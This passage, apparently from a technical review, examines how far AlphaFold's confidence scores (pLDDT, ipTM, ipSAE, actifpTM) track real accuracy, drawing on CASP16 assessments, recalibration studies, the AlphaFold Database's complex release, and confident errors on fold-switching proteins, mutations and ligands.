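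Ranks can also make a selection look worse than it was. For T1292, many models had nearly the same TM-score, so a model could rank far down the list and be almost as good as the first. For T1249v2, no group's choice reached a DockQ of 0.3, but the models in the pool were so poor that a better judge could not have chosen a much better one. On each of the two measures, at least one group found the best model for 10 targets.

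### AlphaFold3 rates its own interfaces

CASP16 also included a direct comparison of a system's self-estimates with outside estimates of the same models. Fadini and colleagues took 130 models from AF3-Server, five for each of 26 complexes, and assessed how well each outside method had rated the interface residues. They then assessed AlphaFold3's own pLDDT, averaged over each residue's atoms, in the same way.

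AlphaFold3 ranked among the best methods. It did particularly well on lDDT and CAD and less well on PatchDockQ and PatchQS, which focus on how the chains fit together. pLDDT is a local score and is not meant to predict those two measures. The other groups with the best self-estimates showed a similar pattern. Overall, the assessors judged self-estimates for interface residues to be on a par with those from dedicated outside methods.

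The comparison is uneven in more than one direction. AlphaFold3 could use everything its network had computed while making the model, and two of the four measures were close to the quantity that its pLDDT predicts. The assessors also included only targets for which AF3-Server had produced at least one model with a QS-score of 0.6 or more. This excluded the complexes on which all five of its models had failed, which are the cases where a user would most want a warning from an outside judge.

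Other conditions favoured the outside methods. Those that used consensus could compare each AlphaFold3 model with models from many other groups, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. The comparison also left out PAE and ipTM, AlphaFold3's scores for the placement of chains. A fairer test of AlphaFold3's confidence estimates for contacts between chains would include them.

### An outside judge without deep learning

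If most outside judges rely on AlphaFold in some way, a method that doesn't may detect different errors. SHORTLE, David Shortle's entry from Johns Hopkins University, used no deep learning. It scored each model on a set of statistics about protein structure and compared the results with those for 6,000 high-resolution structures from the Protein Data Bank. Models that looked unusual by comparison received low ratings.

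SHORTLE took part only in QMODE3. It did not rank first in any of the three groups of targets, but it had the most consistent results, as the ranks of four entries show.

| Entry | Main approach | Single proteins | Homomers | Heteromers | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORTLE | single-model, no deep learning | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| MIEnsembles-Server | quasi-single-model | 3 | 13 | 4 | 20 |
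| MULTICOM_LLM | mostly consensus | 10 | 1 | 21 | 32 |
| GuijunLab-Human | consensus and quasi-single-model | 18 | 15 | 2 | 35 |

Fadini and colleagues checked whether their choice of measures had favoured methods that do well on single proteins. When they rescored the complexes using only interface measures, SHORTLE and MIEnsembles-Server were still the top two overall. SHORTLE also had the best total when they left out single proteins, although all 6,000 of its comparison structures were single chains.

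SHORTLE's result shows that simple statistics about real proteins contain useful information about which AlphaFold2 models are good, but not that SHORTLE is a better judge than AlphaFold2. The top ten groups had very similar scores, especially on complexes, so small changes to the analysis could reorder them. A sum of ranks also favors a method that never does badly, even if it is never the best. On heteromers, SHORTLE came seventh among entrants that AlphaFold2's own scores outperformed. The two methods are very different, but both rely on protein structures from the same archive.

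For someone who already has AlphaFold's confidence scores, whether an independent method adds information matters more than whether it is better. A weak score can improve a strong one if the two make different mistakes. Roy and colleagues saw this when they developed MULTICOM_qa on 21 complexes from CASP14. Their consensus score alone had an average selection loss of 0.118. A separate score, based on a neural network's prediction of which residues touch across an interface, did much worse, at 0.204. Combining the two rankings, with a weight of 0.6 for consensus and 0.4 for contacts, reduced the loss to 0.105.

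The loss rose to 0.156 when the team added two more scores that also measured similarity between models and took a plain average of all four. They concluded that the extra scores were weaker and largely repeated what the first consensus score already measured. The test was small, and the team chose the combination after seeing how the separate scores had done on the same targets. The blind round that followed gave the combination some support in individual cases. For T1179o, it chose a model with a TM-score of 0.90, while consensus alone would have chosen one with 0.85.

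CASP16 ranked SHORTLE and AlphaFold2's scores separately, so its results don't show how well the two would have done together. Anyone could test the combination without waiting for new experiments if the submissions and reference structures are available.

### Interfaces only: CASP17

CASP16 returned single proteins to third-party assessment as part of QMODE3, but CASP removed them again for CASP17 in 2026. The participants' models that outside judges rated came from a second modelling stage, in which predictors already knew how many copies of each chain a complex contained. Limiting the judges to interfaces focuses their work on the part of the problem where self-estimates are weakest, but it also means that CASP17 can't settle the disagreement over single proteins.

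The only third-party results announced so far are the first places that the Nankai–Tianjin team claims for itself, according to Mao and Yang. Wei Zheng, one of the team's two leaders, was also a developer of MIEnsembles-Server. The team's new system, EnsembleFold, runs several structure predictors in parallel and selects among their models, so reliable accuracy estimates are also important to its structure predictions. The announcement doesn't compare the team's estimates with a consensus baseline or with the confidence scores of the systems that made the models. First place among outside judges would mean much less if ipTM had done better, as it did on heteromers in CASP16.

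## Can a confidence score be read as a probability of being right?

A laboratory about to spend months on a predicted complex needs to know how likely the prediction is to be right. None of AlphaFold's confidence scores gives that probability, although many users read them as probabilities because they run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. CASP's results don't provide it either, because the assessors compare predicted scores with measured scores or check only whether the scores are in the right order.

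### Expected scores and customary cutoffs

A pLDDT of 90 is a forecast that the residue will score 90 on lDDT, meaning that the model should reproduce about 90% of the residue's local distances, averaged over the four tolerances. This is different from a 90% chance that the residue is right. Stating that chance requires a threshold for counting a residue as right, such as an lDDT of at least 70.

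Two residues with the same pLDDT can have different chances of reaching a given score. Both residues in the earlier example have a pLDDT of 81. By the network's estimates, the one with a spread of possible scores has a 90% chance of reaching 70 and a 70% chance of reaching 90, while the other is certain to reach 70 and has no chance of reaching 90.

The developers' 2021 paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, adds to the confusion by describing pLDDT as well "calibrated". It compared pLDDT with measured lDDT-Cα for about 2.8 million residues in 10,215 recent chains. This comparison tests whether residues with a pLDDT of 90 have a measured score of about 90. It doesn't show what share of them pass any particular threshold.

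*The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold* attributes the customary pLDDT cutoffs to AlphaFold's developers. They treated values above 90 as high confidence, 70 to 90 as intermediate and 50 to 70 as low, and advised users to disregard the coordinates of residues below 50. In AlphaFold's models of human proteins, these four bands contain 39%, 24%, 10% and 27% of the residues. According to EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, both backbone and side chains are typically accurate above 90, while above 70 the backbone is usually correct but some side chains are out of place. The labels vary, however, and *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives 70 as the rule-of-thumb cutoff for high confidence.

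Cutoffs for ipTM vary more. *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions* treats a value above 0.75 as highly confident and one below 0.6 as a likely failure, then relaxes the cutoff to 0.4 because disordered regions lower the score. Varga, Ovchinnikov and Schueler-Furman (2025), in *actifpTM*, give the usual threshold for a reliable ipTM as 0.8 or 0.85. The Australian Protein Design Initiative's *Scores for assessing predicted structures* comes close to stating probabilities when it says a complex "might be" real above 0.6 and is "probably" real above 0.8.

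Some cutoffs do come from systematic tests. *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions* (2025) derived its cutoffs from 223 complexes of two different chains. Of the scores tested, ipTM and a weighted sum of ipTM and pTM best separated correct from incorrect predictions. Even the best cutoff only divides models into accepted and rejected. It doesn't show how many of the accepted models are wrong, and a cutoff chosen on one set of proteins may work poorly on another.

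### From a score to a probability

Suppose ten models, each of a different complex, all have an ipTM of 0.8. Someone who read 0.8 as a probability of being right would expect eight of them to pass the chosen quality threshold, but experiments later show that five do.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

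Brier score = mean of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here each of the five passes contributes 0.2² = 0.04, and each of the five failures contributes 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.34. Lower is better, and predicting 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so reading these ipTM values as probabilities is less accurate than giving every model a 50% chance.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated probabilities with success rates. One sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width, and takes a weighted average of the gaps:

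ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |fraction that passed − average stated probability|

All ten models fall into the same bin, so the ECE is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.30. Changing every 0.8 to 0.5 would reduce the ECE to zero but would not help anyone decide which five models to trust. The Brier score reflects this, because it would fall only to 0.25.

Isotonic regression finds suitable replacement values from cases with known outcomes. It chooses the mapping from score to probability that gives the lowest Brier score on those cases, on condition that a higher score never receives a lower probability. Suppose the ten ipTM values differ slightly, rising from 0.76 to 0.85 in steps of 0.01, and the outcomes in that order are

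0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the method averages the two, and it repeats this until no value is higher than the next. The third to fifth models (1, 0, 0) each get 1/3, and the sixth to eighth (1, 1, 0) each get 2/3. The first two keep 0 and the last two keep 1. The Brier score on these ten models drops from 0.33 to 0.13.

That improvement is overstated, since two failures don't justify a probability of exactly zero. A fair test applies the mapping to complexes not used to fit it. The mapping also can't improve the ranking, because it preserves the order of the scores, apart from creating ties.

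### Recalibrating ipTM

*Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) uses isotonic regression to convert ipTM into the probability that an interface passes a DockQ threshold. It fits separate mappings for 0.23, 0.49 and 0.80, the customary cutoffs for acceptable, medium and high quality. AlphaFold's developers never trained ipTM to predict DockQ, so there was no particular reason to expect its raw values to match these success rates.

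The larger of Sagadinov and colleagues' two main datasets contains AlphaFold3 models of antibodies bound to their targets (antigens). They fitted the mappings on 269,105 models of 7,045 complexes and tested them on 62,681 models of 1,257 complexes from a later period. The other dataset has 5,496 observations from 1,922 general complexes of two to six chains, modelled with AlphaFold-Multimer. For this dataset, they fitted the mappings on four fifths of the complexes and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating the process until each fifth had been used for testing. The tests were retrospective, unlike CASP, but they never tested a mapping on a complex used to fit it.

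| Test set and DockQ threshold | Brier score, raw ipTM | Brier score, recalibrated | ECE, raw ipTM | ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antibody–antigen, 0.23 | 0.121 | 0.093 | 0.146 | 0.028 |
| antibody–antigen, 0.49 | 0.133 | 0.082 | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| antibody–antigen, 0.80 | 0.203 | 0.072 | 0.334 | 0.013 |
| general, 0.23 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.020 |
| general, 0.49 | 0.173 | 0.119 | 0.196 | 0.009 |
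| general, 0.80 | 0.322 | 0.106 | 0.443 | 0.012 |

The raw calibration error rises with the threshold because fewer models pass a stricter test, while a model's ipTM stays the same. For general complexes at a DockQ threshold of 0.80, the raw values differed from the observed success rates by 44 percentage points on average. After recalibration, the error was below 3 points in every row. The Brier scores are best compared within a row, since rare events are easier to score well on. For example, if only 10% of models pass, a forecaster who always predicts 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09.

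Raw ipTM ranked models well. Its ROC area on the antibody set was between 0.927 and 0.938, and recalibration changed it by no more than 0.001. On the general set, recalibration lowered the area by 0.006 or 0.007, which Sagadinov and colleagues attribute to ties. Recalibration therefore won't help a user choose a better model, but it does help predict how many of the chosen models will pass.

A score fitted to DockQ itself still needs a separate mapping for each threshold, because one number per model can't match three different success rates. An existing score, pDockQ2, predicts DockQ from pLDDT and PAE at the interface. On the antibody set, its calibration errors were 0.193, 0.126 and 0.028 at the three thresholds, so it happened to work well as a probability at the strictest one, 0.80. When Sagadinov and colleagues refitted it to antibody complexes, the errors at the two lower thresholds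 fell to 0.097 and 0.073, but the error at 0.80 rose to 0.131.

### When the population changes

Sagadinov and colleagues next applied the mapping fitted on general complexes, unchanged, to 304 complexes from a benchmark for the AlphaFold Database. Each was a pair of chains with an experimental structure for comparison.

| DockQ threshold | Brier score, raw ipTM | Brier score, transferred mapping | ECE, raw ipTM | ECE, transferred mapping |
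|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.102 | 0.116 |
| 0.49 | 0.146 | 0.187 | 0.092 | 0.163 |
| 0.80 | 0.212 | 0.112 | 0.309 | 0.081 |

At the two lower thresholds, the transferred mapping was worse than no mapping, but it helped at 0.80, where the raw values were so far off that even a poorly fitting correction improved them.

A mapping can fail in this way even if the score separates correct models from incorrect ones equally well in both populations. Suppose that 60% of correct models and 20% of incorrect ones have an ipTM near 0.8. If half of all models are correct, the chance that a model with this score is correct is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%. If only a fifth are correct, the chance is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) = 43%. ipTM still ranked models about as well on the database set, with a ROC area of 0.886 at the lowest threshold, compared with 0.891 on general complexes.

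Refitting the mapping on a small number of solved cases from the new population restored most of the lost performance. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted new mappings on 5 to 90 of the database complexes and tested each on the rest. At a DockQ of 0.80, even the mappings fitted on the smallest sets clearly improved on raw ipTM. At the two lower thresholds, the mappings needed about 30 complexes to bring the calibration error below that of raw ipTM, and the Brier score improved more slowly. For antibodies, mappings fitted on 50 labelled models beat raw ipTM on both measures at every threshold, and the gains largely levelled off between 500 and 1,000 models.

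Those 50 models are not equivalent to 50 models of one antibody. Models of the same target tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from the same sequences and the same network. The antibody test set has about 50 models per complex. If the correlation between the outcomes of two models of the same complex were 0.8, a standard formula for clustered samples would give

62,681 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) ≈ 1,560 independent cases,

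not many more than the 1,257 complexes. Sagadinov and colleagues likewise say that the effective sample size is closer to the number of complexes. A random draw of 50 models from their training data would almost always cover close to 50 different complexes. A laboratory that generated 50 models of a single complex, and then solved its structure, would have learned the outcome of roughly one case.

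Even 30 cases may be hard to get, since each requires an experimental structure. The study also stratified its subsets, presumably so that each had about the same share of passes as the full set. A laboratory's first 30 structures might be unusually easy or hard, and its mapping would then be less accurate than the published curves suggest.

### Repairing ipTM for floppy chains

ipTM means different things in different populations partly because its formula averages over whole chains, not just the interface. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, shows the effect with two human proteins, KRAS and the part of RAF1 that binds it. With only the folded parts as input, AlphaFold-Multimer gave an ipTM of 0.9. Adding a disordered tail to RAF1 alone left the score at 0.9, because ipTM keeps the best alignment, and an alignment on a well-placed RAF1 residue still averaged over a fully folded KRAS.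 With 120 disordered residues on each protein, ipTM fell to 0.59, although the predicted interface had not changed. Every alignment's average now included disordered residues. For the best alignment, 59% of the KRAS residues scored about 0.9 and the other 41% about 0.2, which gives an average of 0.61, close to the reported score.

Most benchmark sequences come from the Protein Data Bank, where experimenters have often trimmed such tails, but users who don't know which parts bind usually start with the full sequence. A cutoff chosen on trimmed proteins will then reject many correct interfaces.

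Dunbrack's replacement, ipSAE, counts only pairs of residues in different chains whose PAE is below a cutoff, for which he suggests 10 or 15 Å:

ipSAE(A→B) = the highest value, over all residues i in chain A, of the mean of 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ/d₀)²), for j in chain B with PAEᵢⱼ below the cutoff

The final score is the higher of A→B and B→A. The distance d₀ now depends on how many residues in the second chain pass the cutoff, not on the length of the chains. Without this change, a few residue pairs with low PAE by chance could produce a high score. RAF1 and RIPK1, two proteins not known to bind each other, scored 0.46 with the PAE cutoff and the old d₀ of 11.75 Å. Because only 75 residues passed the cutoff for the best alignment, the new d₀ is about 3 Å and the score drops to 0.04.

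Varga and colleagues' actifpTM instead weights each pair of residues by AlphaFold's estimated probability that they lie within 8 Å of each other. Floppy tails have little chance of contact, so they contribute almost nothing. When the team lengthened a peptide bound to the protein SIAH1, the bound part looked much the same, but ipTM fell from 0.93 to 0.69, while actifpTM fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Calculating actifpTM requires a change to AlphaFold's code, which ColabFold includes, but anyone can calculate ipSAE from the standard output files.

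Dunbrack compared both scores on six pairs of proteins. He used full-length sequences, except in the pair with lysozyme, where he used only one domain of RAF1. The ipSAE values below use a 10 Å cutoff.

| Pair of proteins | Predicted interface | ipTM | actifpTM | ipSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDM2 and p53 | correct | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| SIAH1 and CACYBP | correct | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| KEAP1 and NF2L2 | correct | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
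| MAPK10 and SH3BP5 | differs from experiment | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| RAF1 and lysozyme | presumably do not bind | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| RAF1 and RIPK1 | not known to bind | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The correct model of MDM2 and p53 has a lower ipTM than the model of RAF1 and lysozyme, but both newer scores rank the MDM2 model higher. The two newer scores disagree most about MAPK10, where AlphaFold put the wrong stretch of SH3BP5 into the binding site and placed the right one about 100 Å away. Varga and colleagues reply that a score of 0.69 is below the level at which they would trust a prediction, and that the other stretch might really bind, though weakly.

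Six pairs are too few to show which score is better. Dunbrack's larger test had 40 true pairs and 70 false ones made by mixing up their partners, and ipSAE separated the two groups more cleanly than ipTM. He says ipSAE still needs testing as a way to rank models of the same complex. Sagadinov and colleagues also found that ipSAE's performance depends heavily on which complexes are tested. On the 304 database complexes, ipSAE had the highest ROC area of any score they tested, 0.911 at the lowest threshold. On antibodies it had the lowest, 0.754, compared with 0.927 for ipTM.

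Neither actifpTM nor ipSAE is a probability. The three correct interfaces in the table have an actifpTM of at least 0.93 and an ipSAE of at most 0.73, so a cutoff that suits one score would be wrong for the other. On the database set, raw ipSAE had calibration errors of 0.122, 0.082 and 0.212 and needed recalibration, as ipTM did.

### What a database of confident models leaves out

The AlphaFold Database began to include complexes in March 2026, according to Instruct-ERIC's *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026). In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues report predicting about 23.4 million homodimers (pairs of identical chains) and 7.6 million heterodimers (pairs of different chains). They gave individual pages to the 1,754,242 homodimers with an ipSAE of at least 0.6 in both directions, an average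 pLDDT of at least 70, and no more than ten clashes between backbone atoms.

The ipSAE cutoff was chosen using 1,968 proteins whose experimental structure is a homodimer and 2,211 whose structure is a single chain. Of the proteins that passed the cutoff, 85.9% were homodimers, and 65.5% of the homodimers passed. These figures measure how well the score separates homodimers from single-chain proteins. A real homodimer predicted with its chains in the wrong arrangement would still count as a success, so 85.9% is not the probability that a released interface is right.

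The figure would also change in a different population. The two percentages imply that about 210 of the 2,211 single-chain proteins passed, or 9.6%. Nearly half the proteins in this test were homodimers. If only one in five were, and the pass rates stayed the same, homodimers would make up 63% of the proteins that passed instead of 86%.

The pass rates probably differ too. Only 7.5% of the 23.4 million predictions passed all three filters, which is less than the share of known single-chain proteins that passed the ipSAE filter alone. The extra filters may explain some of this gap. Another likely reason is that whole proteomes contain many floppy or poorly understood proteins that rarely appear in the Protein Data Bank. The share of released homodimers that are real could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark suggests.

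Han and colleagues were more cautious with heterodimers. Only 56,956 passed the same filters, and these were more often pairs of chains with similar lengths and sequences. This suggested that the filters favoured heterodimers that resemble homodimers, so the team held them back for further calibration. In September 2026, the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database added 5,279 heterodimers and 7,430 homodimers from viruses, all described as high-confidence.

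The website sorts the homodimers from the first release into three bands by ipSAE. It labels the lowest band, from 0.6 to 0.7, "low-confidence", although all 342,738 entries in it passed the filters for high-confidence complexes. A user who sees only one of these labels could be misled. The labels would be easier to interpret if each came with the share of interfaces in that band that reach a given DockQ.

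Selecting by confidence also removes most models that would have carried a warning, so the errors that remain have high scores. Researchers who train new systems on the released complexes may pass those errors on. A complex's absence from the website is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because about a third of the known homodimers in the benchmark failed the cutoff. Complexes from bacteria and archaea passed at more than three times the rate of those from animals, plants and fungi, and Han and colleagues think that longer, more disordered proteins are part of the reason.

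Sameer Velankar, whose team runs the database, warns in The Scientist that the models may not show exactly how two proteins interact. Users can flag errors, which helps correct individual entries but won't produce an error rate, because nobody counts the entries that users checked and found correct. The organisers could get an error rate by comparing newly published experimental structures with every matching entry, including the predictions that failed the filters. Judging by the 304-complex test, about 30 such comparisons for each kind of complex might be enough for a first estimate.

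## When is the system confident and wrong?

High confidence can mislead a user in two ways. The score may be wrong, as when a residue with a pLDDT of 90 turns out to have an lDDT of 40. Recalibration can correct this kind of error. Or the score may be a fair estimate of lDDT, but the user wants to know something else, such as whether the protein has a second shape, whether a mutation will distort it, or whether a drug will bind to it. AlphaFold's pLDDT is trained to predict how closely a model matches one experimental structure, residue by residue, so even a perfect pLDDT would not answer those questions. Answering them requires a different score or an experiment.

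### Errors inside high-confidence regions

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold2 models with 102 electron density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal lie. They used maps because a published structure can be wrong where the map is unclear. They calculated the maps using AlphaFold's models and not the published structures, so any bias in the maps should favour AlphaFold. Even so, the published structures matched the maps better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's models.

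The team also aligned each model with the published structure and measured how far each residue's central backbone carbon was from its published position.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Large errors are much rarer at a pLDDT above 90, but most residues score that high. Multiplying the second column by the fourth shows that about two thirds of all errors above 2 Å are in this group. Discarding residues below the customary cutoff of 70 would have removed only about an eighth of all errors above 2 Å.

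Some of these differences may not be mistakes. The same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. In published pairs of such structures, the median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å. This variation could therefore account for perhaps half of the 10%.

Many of the remaining errors come from slight bends that shift whole regions, which are covered by PAE but not by pLDDT. Terwilliger and colleagues removed such distortions by smoothly warping each model towards the published structure. The median difference for a whole chain fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, the same as between pairs of crystal structures after warping. But the warped models still had a correlation of only 0.67 with the maps, so local errors remained. In one coral enzyme, the backbone of residues 137 to 142 missed the density even though their pLDDT was above 90.

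Another gap in AlphaFold2's pLDDT is that it covers only the backbone, not the side chains. To test side chains separately, the team attached each predicted one to the published backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the published ones, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. The corresponding figures for pairs of crystal structures were 6% and 2%. Errors matter most in the residues that the experimenters had discussed by name in their papers, and 7% of those (53 of 733) also had side chains that contradicted the map.

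Terwilliger and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the developers' finding that pLDDT is unbiased. A score can be right on average even if one confident residue in ten is more than 2 Å out of place. The share of residues with a pLDDT above 90 was more than twice that in AlphaFold's models of human proteins, which made their sample unusually easy in that respect. Despite these errors, AlphaFold models were good enough to begin solving 208 of the 215 crystal structures from which the 102 maps came, according to the review *AlphaFold two years on*. Earlier attempts to solve most of these structures using known structures had probably failed.

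### Proteins with two shapes

Some proteins switch between two folds, so the same stretch of sequence may form helices in one and strands in the other. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 such proteins. Both folds of every protein were already public when DeepMind trained the release of AlphaFold2 used in the study. The more than 280,000 models from all methods combined included both folds for 32 of the proteins, while AlphaFold3 by itself produced both for seven.

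The most successful method, AF-Cluster, sorts the related sequences in an alignment into small groups and runs AlphaFold2 on each group separately, in the hope that different groups carry evidence for different shapes. It found the second shape of 18 proteins, but only seven of these remained when Chakravarty and colleagues kept just the high-confidence models. The share of AF-Cluster's models that matched neither known shape was about 30% overall, but nearly 70% among those with the highest confidence.

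A shape that nobody has observed might still exist, for example as a brief intermediate between the two known folds. Chakravarty and colleagues checked this for PimA, a bacterial enzyme with two known intermediates, and found neither among about 1,400 models. They also used AlphaFold2's structure module to rank the two real structures of each protein. It ranked the more stable one higher half the time, no better than chance, although the same procedure had reliably separated good models from bad ones for 283 other proteins.

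The results were worse for seven proteins whose second shape was missing from the training data. Five of them were distant relatives of RfaH, a bacterial protein whose two shapes are well known. AlphaFold found the second shape for only one of the seven, the relative whose switching part had the sequence most like RfaH's. AF-Cluster built the second shape for four of the five relatives, but with an average pLDDT of 50 or less. It also built that shape, again with low confidence, for two control proteins that don't switch, so neither the models nor their scores could show which proteins switch.

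Chakravarty and colleagues think AlphaFold has memorised some of its training structures. One part of the protein RfaH forms helices when it is attached to the rest of the protein and strands when it is alone. When the team entered only the sequence of that part, with no related sequences, all 25 models wrongly had helices. AlphaFold3 was also confidently wrong about a complex of two copies of the human immune protein XCL1. Its models were more than 16 Å from the experimental structure, but the ordered regions of the top two had an average pLDDT above 70.

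Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-Cluster, had reported a more favourable result in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*. Their method produced both shapes of RfaH, with an average pLDDT of 84.2 for the first and 73.9 for the second. The full alignment had produced only the second, with a pLDDT of 68.6. They suggest that clustering separates conflicting evidence in the alignment, which would explain why both scores were higher.

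Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, dispute this explanation. They found that random samples of sequences worked better than clusters, and that AF-Cluster wrongly predicted that some single-fold proteins switch folds. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* reports a test of CFold, a related system whose training data lacked the proteins' second shapes. Given sequence clusters, CFold predicted none of these shapes both accurately and confidently. The two sets of results are compatible if confidence rises for second shapes that were in AlphaFold's training data, as RfaH's was, but confidence would then be little help in finding an unknown second shape.

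Several of the critical studies share authors, so the blind results are a useful check. In CASP16, ten targets had more than one shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the assessors counted five as partial successes, and that predictors accurately modelled a previously unknown state for only one, the ligand-bound form of a barrel-shaped membrane protein. Even for that protein, the archive held distant relatives in a similar state. Newer systems such as Boltz-2 also tend to give one dominant shape, according to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. A high pLDDT may be accurate for that shape, but it is not evidence that the protein has no others.

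### Mutations

A similar problem arises when a user changes one residue and asks what happens to the structure. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, a preprint, collected crystal structures for 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a mutant that differs by one residue. Two crystal structures of the same protein are never identical, so they needed a baseline:

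1. For each normal protein, they took at least five crystal structures and measured how much the distances between a residue and its neighbours vary from one structure to another.
2. They measured how much the same distances differ between the normal protein and the mutant.
3. They divided the second figure by the first. A ratio of 1 means that the mutation changed no more than ordinary variation would.

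The average ratio was about 2 at the mutated residue and fell close to 1 beyond 12 to 15 Å. Liu and colleagues then recalculated the ratios using AlphaFold3's models in place of the experimental mutant structures. The predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of about 0.55 across all the mutations, but only about 0.2 for mutations whose effect exceeded ordinary variation by more than five standard deviations. In one detailed example, a channel protein, AlphaFold3 gave the mutant the normal protein's structure.

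Selecting only the confident models did not improve the correlation, which was about the same at every level of pLDDT. Among models with a pLDDT of at least 90, it fell faster as the structural changes grew larger. The results were also worse for 181 mutants published after AlphaFold3's data cutoff that had no exact match in its training data, and the correlation was negative for the largest changes in that group. Boltz-2 did about as well as AlphaFold3 on the full set.

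Part of the drop from 0.55 to 0.2 could be a statistical effect, because a correlation tends to shrink when one keeps only a narrow range of cases. Liu and colleagues have a comparison that makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The change in how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water had a correlation of about 0.6 with the structural change, and that figure stayed almost constant when they kept only the large changes. (It can't replace AlphaFold3 as a predictor, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure.)

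pLDDT may still have been a good estimate of lDDT for most of these models. Suppose that a mutation changes all the distances around a residue by 0.4 Å, and the system returns the normal structure. Every distance is within the strictest tolerance of 0.5 Å, so the residue has an lDDT of 100 even though the model missed the whole effect of the mutation. If the distances change by 0.8 Å, the residue still scores 75. A high pLDDT is then correct, and irrelevant to the user's question.

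Systems sometimes predict the effect of a mutation. In CASP15, several groups correctly predicted a case in which a single mutation caused two chains to exchange domains, an arrangement not seen before.

### Small molecules

In CASP16, AlphaFold3 placed small molecules on proteins with a median error of just over 1 Å. The organisers suggest 1 Å as a realistic limit for a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and roughly half the placements would meet it. The field usually counts anything within 2.5 Å as a success. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the archive already held structures of many of them with similar molecules bound. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the accuracy of such systems fell steeply on new kinds of complex. These figures measure only placement, so they don't show whether AlphaFold3's confidence fell when its placements were wrong.

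Even a correct and confident placement is weak evidence of strong binding. Predictors in CASP16 also had to rank compounds by how tightly they bind, and their rankings had a Kendall's τ of only 0.42 against experiment (1 is a perfect ranking, 0 a random one). The agreement did not improve when the organisers gave them the experimental structures, so a score for a structure's accuracy is unlikely to help predict binding strength either.

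Some direct evidence for this comes from mutations that make the protein BTK resistant to the drug fenebrutinib. In tests by Gao and colleagues, pLDDT had a correlation of 0.03 with the change in binding strength, so a user who looked only at pLDDT would have had no sign that the drug no longer bound well.

### When confidence becomes the thing optimised

Protein designers often generate many candidate sequences, predict a structure for each, and keep the candidates with the highest confidence. This selection can make an otherwise reasonable score too optimistic. Suppose the true lDDTs of 1,000 candidates average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and each candidate's pLDDT equals its true lDDT plus a random error with mean zero and the same standard deviation. On average, the highest pLDDT will be about 93, but that candidate's true lDDT will be only about 81. With ten candidates, the figures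 are about 81 and 75.

The scores in this example are right on average over the whole pool, but the highest ones are partly due to chance. If pLDDT were calibrated at every level within the pool, candidates with a score of 93 would have an average measured lDDT of 93, and the scores of the selected candidates would not overstate their accuracy. AlphaFold2's scores were close to calibrated at every level across thousands of natural proteins. That may not hold for many variants of one design, which have no evolutionary history and may differ from natural proteins in other ways.

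Some designers alter a sequence step by step to raise its confidence score. An overestimate raises the score just as a real improvement does, so the search can drift towards sequences on which the network makes unusually large errors. A second predictor trained on the same archive offers only partial protection.

The harm from selecting the most confident models depends on whether confidence tracks accuracy within the pool. It did not for fold-switching proteins, and the share of models that matched neither known shape more than doubled among the most confident ones. But picking the most confident model from a MassiveFold pool lost little accuracy in CASP16, and in tests by AlphaFold3's developers, its top-ranked antibody models kept improving with more runs. These last two cases are easier than design because the sequence was fixed and came from a real protein.

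Even when a model is correct, its confidence score may not show that the protein has a second fold. Sa1, a designed protein of 95 residues, switches from one fold to another as the temperature changes. In tests by Chakravarty and colleagues, 98.8% of the models had one of these folds and none had the other. A designer who wanted a protein with a single stable shape could have accepted Sa1 based on those models, and only a laboratory test would have revealed the second shape.

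### Low confidence without a mistake

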